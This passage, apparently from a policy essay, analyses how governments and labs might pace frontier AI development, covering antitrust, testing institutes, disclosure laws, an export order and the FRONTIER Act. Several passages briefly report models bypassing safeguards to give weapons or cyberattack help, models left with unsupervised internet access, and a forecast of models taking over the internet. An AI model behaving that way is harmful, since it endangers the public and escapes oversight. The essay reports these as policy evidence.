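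SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case from the other companies' and take it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case was still only a proposed class action. The plaintiffs may struggle most to prove that there was an agreement at all, since several executives praising the same essay does not clearly amount to one.

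### What only a government can do

Officials can promise not to sue the labs, but they cannot stop customers from suing, and antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $5 a month each for six months, the loss would be $600 million and the damages $1.8 billion. Existing exceptions, such as a law that reduces penalties for some joint research, give only partial protection.

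Congress could exempt an agreement to slow down from antitrust law, or the government could itself limit the pace of AI development. If the government set the limit, the labs would not need an agreement, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

An agreement to slow down would also be hard to enforce. Courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so a lab that broke a secret promise to slow down would owe its partners nothing. Even a legal contract would bind only the labs that signed it. Amodei preferred regulation for this reason, writing that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But an American law would not bind a lab in China.

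A binding rule is possible but would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Are the leading labs trying to protect themselves?

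Some critics think the talk of safety hides an attempt to limit competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares Amodei's plan to raising rivals' costs, a strategy in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which many start-ups could not pay. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

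However, Amodei's outline would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs and leave the company open to lawsuits, neither of which a company seeking protection would choose.

The waiting period might even help Anthropic's rivals. Suppose the leading lab finishes a model on 1 January and a rival matches it on 1 April. With a wait of 75 days, the leader can start using its model to build the next one on 17 March. If the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, as in Anthropic's own trial, the rival can start on 1 April, and the leader's advantage shrinks from three months to 15 days. If Congress applied the wait to every capable model, the rival would have to wait too, and the leader would keep its advantage.

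The choice of evaluators is harder to defend. METR, which Amodei named as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative points out that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that Anthropic's friends would end up controlling the whole industry. A rival would have good reason to distrust an evaluator with such ties, even though the ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong. A government could deal with most of these concerns by choosing and paying the evaluators itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs a small AI company, objects that Amodei's plan does nothing to make sure officials use their powers well.

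People who want regulation can share these doubts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the company that is winning the race should set the pace. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

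### Could they simply slow down?

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman on 13 September to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his argument that their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission. He added that slowing down was in their interest, because customers want reliable models and the companies could face huge lawsuits after a damaging cyberattack.

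Later events partly support Sacks. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their work without a law or a waiver. But they do not seem to be the only companies at the frontier, since Google says that its newest model ranks first on an index of coding agents. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Sacks also told the two companies to stop asking for an antitrust exemption while suggesting that they could agree not to build superintelligence, but an agreement between duopolists is the kind most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

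Other critics say the danger is exaggerated. Il Foglio points out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and that Amodei does not explain how he got from that breach to predicting models that could take over the internet within a year. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, which nobody can check before March 2027. But the case for caution does not depend on that date, because even a very small chance of an extremely large loss can justify an expensive precaution. The forecast matters more in deciding how long to delay, because a year's delay costs far more than a six-week one and so needs better evidence.

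### What kind of game was it?

Some of the evidence fits an assurance game. OpenAI complained that it did not know what standards its rivals were following, and that information matters most to a lab that would be careful if its rivals were. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, so the endorsements are weak evidence of which game the labs are in.

Neither game in its simple form explains why Anthropic and OpenAI paused while others continued. One explanation is that the game changes with the length of the delay. Suppose there are two labs, and a delay by either one benefits both by making an accident less likely. A lab that delays alone also falls behind the other.

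| Length of delay | Benefit to each lab when one waits | Loss from falling behind | Gain from getting ahead | What a lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5 | 3 | 2 | Waits whatever its rival does |
| Four months | 8 | 10 | 6 | Waits only if its rival does |
| One year | 10 | 30 | 20 | Hurries whatever its rival does |

At one year, each lab would gain 20 if both waited, but a lab could get 30 by hurrying while its rival waited. That is a prisoner's dilemma. The same two labs are in an assurance game at four months, and at six weeks they have no conflict at all. This would explain why Anthropic tries a wait of 14 days by itself and asks Congress for 60 to 90. (A company that mainly wanted to slow its rivals might do the same.)

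Amodei believes one lab's example can also change what its rivals want. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If so, competition for staff gives labs a reason to be more careful. He admits that this works best for the leading lab, and that leading also speeds up the race.

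One case over a few months cannot settle which explanation is right. It does show that a lab can delay a major training run without a law or a recent accident forcing it to. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and expected a Congress more willing to regulate, so it had other reasons to look careful.

The lack of a joint limit is also weak evidence that labs cannot cooperate, because the law may have stopped them from trying. A better test would be to make an agreement on speed legal and let inspectors check compliance. If the labs agreed and complied without the threat of fines, that would be good evidence of an assurance game. If they agreed but cheated, the agreement would need penalties. If they could not agree on how long to wait because some thought the danger was small, a waiver and inspections would not be enough, and the government would have to decide whose estimate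 to act on.

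## What governments have provided and required so far

By December 2026, governments had paid for some AI safety work and had begun requiring frontier labs to disclose their risks. No American or European law limited how fast a lab could develop its models.

### Testing and research at public expense

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to find out what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The article reports that they found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and got models to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was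 doubling every eight months. In its summary of that report, the UK government added that safeguards were improving, though every system was still vulnerable.

A single lab could not easily supply this information. It has no access to its rivals' unreleased models, and others would have little reason to trust its verdict on them. AISI can test several labs' models and share what it learns with everyone.

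AISI also funds outside research. In February 2026, its Alignment Project announced grants to 60 projects. AISI put the Alignment Project's total funding at £27 million, some of it from partners, which is enough for about £450,000 per grant. In October, AISI reported its own tests of whether removing dangerous material from training data makes freely downloadable biology models safer. The method worked, but further training might undo its effect. Developers of free models have few customers from whom to recover the cost of such tests, so the market is likely to provide too few of them.

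America's equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, for a total of $15 million, and reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

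| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | Roughly 100 | Around 30 |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the labs' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several | None |
| Power to make a lab act | None | None |

Transformer reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and NIST, its parent agency, lists an April evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. But CAISI's annual budget is only about as much as OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face breach, an estimated $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic's contract with Accenture for outside evaluation is reportedly worth $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's budget.

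A public tester doesn't have to spend as much as a lab, but if it spends too little, it can miss the danger. In July, AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a new model look less capable of cyberattacks than it is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

Government testers can also put outsiders at risk. Eastern Eye reports that AISI gave models unrestricted internet access without supervising them closely enough. The models did no real harm, but the institute suspended further tests of Mythos and tightened its controls. AISI made much the same kind of mistake as OpenAI, even though it had no competitors pressuring it to move quickly.

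### Political control of the American centre

In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent head.

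In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter questioning two White House officials about the decision. The tests cost as much as before, and publishing the results would cost almost nothing, so withholding them wastes much of what taxpayers paid for. Some details would help attackers, but AISI omits those and publishes its general findings.

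Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will soften findings the industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force with 120 days to report on risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

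Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would write CAISI into law, which could make the centre harder to sideline. According to Transformer, the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million. An earlier draft had proposed $100 million.

### What labs have to disclose

Labs have little reason to report their own accidents, since rivals get most of the benefit. California and the European Union now require these reports, and New York and Illinois will require them from January 2027.

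| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
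| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

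(An operation is a single calculation, so the thresholds measure how much computing went into training.)

Every lab can learn from incident reports and can see in published frameworks what its rivals have promised. Illinois's audits will help show whether they keep those promises. Labs in an assurance game need this information, but it does little for labs in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab can hurry and truthfully report that it is hurrying. The EU's requirement that labs reduce risks is closer to a safety standard, though it doesn't limit speed either.

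Maximum fines vary widely. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

Laws that make a company follow its own framework also give it a reason to make vague promises, since only strict ones expose it to fines. This may be one reason most of the leading labs weakened their pledges to pause while publishing fuller frameworks.

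There is little evidence yet about costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, most of which do not concern frontier labs.

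The EU set deadlines in its AI Act that it later postponed because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, but firms that had prepared on time for the postponed rules spent money earlier than they needed to.

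### Two weeks under an export order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It told the company to get a licence before giving access to any foreigner anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The order therefore withdrew models that were already in use. (According to Transformer, the administration separately delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.)

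According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly imposed the controls because an American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. This would let users discover unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. On 26 June, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

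The law firm considers the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and three of the department's own published opinions had held that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not read the order because the government had not published it.

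The order shows that a government can stop a model within hours, which no court or insurer is likely to do. But it had serious faults as regulation. CAISI had tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that those tests counted for little in the decision, which it describes as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers. There was no published standard, so other labs could not know what to avoid. The order bound only one company, so its rivals could keep selling. If companies can get a competitor's product switched off by complaining to officials, they will have a reason to complain whether or not the danger is real.

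### The FRONTIER Act

A bill now before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would replace such improvisation with a procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill places companies in three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it. The sums in the table are totals over three years.

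| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess its safety continuously |

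Under the bill, each breach would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost the company $10 million a day. That is only 7 per cent of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but wilful defiance would also be a crime. No other part of the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, so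 the June export order probably could not be repeated on those grounds.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would avoid some of the problems with private certifiers. It would require evaluators to prove that they are independent of the industry. Officials would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had pointed out the fault and recommended an adequate fix. But AI companies would still hire their own evaluators, and a lenient evaluator could keep a clean record for years if disasters are rare.

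Under the text, safety measures are acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. The untaxed factory in the earlier example would pass that test, although society would have gained more if it had stopped at three batches. A lab could likewise pass while skipping a precaution well worth its cost.

Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, so a dangerous model may one day be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

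This bill would burden small firms less than privacy rules like the EU's do. A company in the large tier has spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so an audit costing $5 million would add at most 1.5 per cent to that spending. Most start-ups that build products on other companies' models would have no duties under the bill. Some supporters want a stronger bill. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

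Progress on the bill has been slow. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill, but not the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI that helps build its successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

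### Washington against the states

The original bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on frontier risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but under the new outline, stricter state laws would still apply.

This is the latest stage in a longer conflict over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on them. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws, and he cut off some broadband grants to states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a fellow Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before a court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy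 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A company preparing for the original law could not have known whether it would take effect.

Economic theory gives some support to a single national rule. A catastrophe would not stop at a state border, so a state that regulates bears the political burden while the other 49 share the benefit. But a large state can do a lot alone. Few labs would give up their customers in California to avoid its law, and the safety frameworks they publish to comply with it are available to everyone.

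Conflicting state rules burden frontier labs less than the industry's complaints suggest. A lab that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines. The complaint is stronger for other kinds of AI law, where states may define products differently. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, said such differences burden smaller businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

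If a national rule overrides state rules, there is a risk that a mistake by Congress would apply everywhere. An earlier draft of the federal legislation would have imposed a three-year block on state rules about how companies build AI models. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of regulation argue that Chinese labs will not slow down if American labs do, so the world would face the same dangers with its most powerful AI under a rival government's control. This is probably the most influential objection in Washington. Its strength depends on how much a rule would slow American labs and how far ahead of Chinese labs they are.

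In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. The labs' unreleased models could make the real gap larger or smaller.

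If Chinese labs kept going, a single wait of 75 days, the middle of the range in Amodei's proposed law, would use up most of a three-month lead, and a second would use up the rest. The objection is therefore serious against limits on speed, but much weaker against the state and European disclosure laws, which mainly require reports and audits that a lab can prepare while its research continues.

The June export order gave China an opening, though it was meant to protect American security. It cut off foreign customers without warning, and some of them will have noticed that Washington cannot switch off a model they have downloaded from a Chinese company.

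A government that wants to protect its lead can do more than leave its labs alone. Most directly, it can control the chips that rivals need. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the model involved. Still, a government that licenses sales on that scale would find it hard to argue that a 75-day wait would endanger the country.

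The objection also assumes that being ahead makes people safer. That is plausible if the main danger is a hostile state using AI as a weapon. But if the danger is an accident that nobody can contain, an American lab could cause it as easily as a Chinese one. A lead then helps mainly by giving the leader time to be careful, and a country that refuses ever to slow down gets no benefit from that time.

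### Rivalry among governments

Governments are better placed than companies to count the cost of a catastrophe, because they represent more of the people it would harm. The earlier example of a catastrophe that kills everyone valued each life at $1 million. If each government counts only its own citizens at that price, a precaution costing $1 billion is worth taking in these cases:

| Who decides | Loss they count | Smallest cut in risk worth $1 billion |
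|---|---|---|
| A lab and its leaders | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Singapore | $6 trillion | 1 in 6,000 |
| United States | $340 trillion | 1 in 340,000 |
| China | $1,400 trillion | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Everyone together | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 8 million |

Even a selfish American government should therefore want far more safety than a lab would choose, but it would still skip many precautions that are worthwhile for the world. Competition with a rival country can also deter it from regulating. Suppose a rule in one country gives both that country and its rival a safety benefit of 3, but shifts a competitive advantage worth 4 from the country that adopts it to the rival. If both adopt the rule, each gains 6 because the shifts cancel out. A country that adopts it alone loses 1, and its rival gains 7. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so the governments are in the same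 prisoner's dilemma that people want them to solve for the labs. But if the rule shifts an advantage worth only 1, as an audit might, a country gains 2 by acting alone and doesn't need to wait for the other.

Smaller countries have the most reason to ask for an agreement, since they can do little about foreign labs alone. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counted 20 countries and the European Union among its supporters. The supporters asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene governments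 when AI passed certain capability levels.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call is not binding and does not say what those levels should be. Its signatories are exposed to the risks of frontier AI but do not govern the companies that develop most of it.

The American refusal fits the administration's wider policy. A week earlier, Trump had rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down. According to NIST, one of CAISI's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the agency best able to help write common standards is also supposed to resist other countries' rules. But senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further discussions on AI safety.

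Two days after the call, the scientist Yoshua Bengio told a UN Security Council meeting on AI that individual countries cannot contain the risks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's compliance. A government gives up little under such a ban if it does not want the weapons, or if it fears its rival's more than it values its own.

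A speed limit would be much harder to agree on. Two governments can regulate their own labs, but because no court can hold them to an agreement with each other, each would need to verify the other's compliance. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. A secret training run can't be detected this way, but it needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could look for if both governments let them in.
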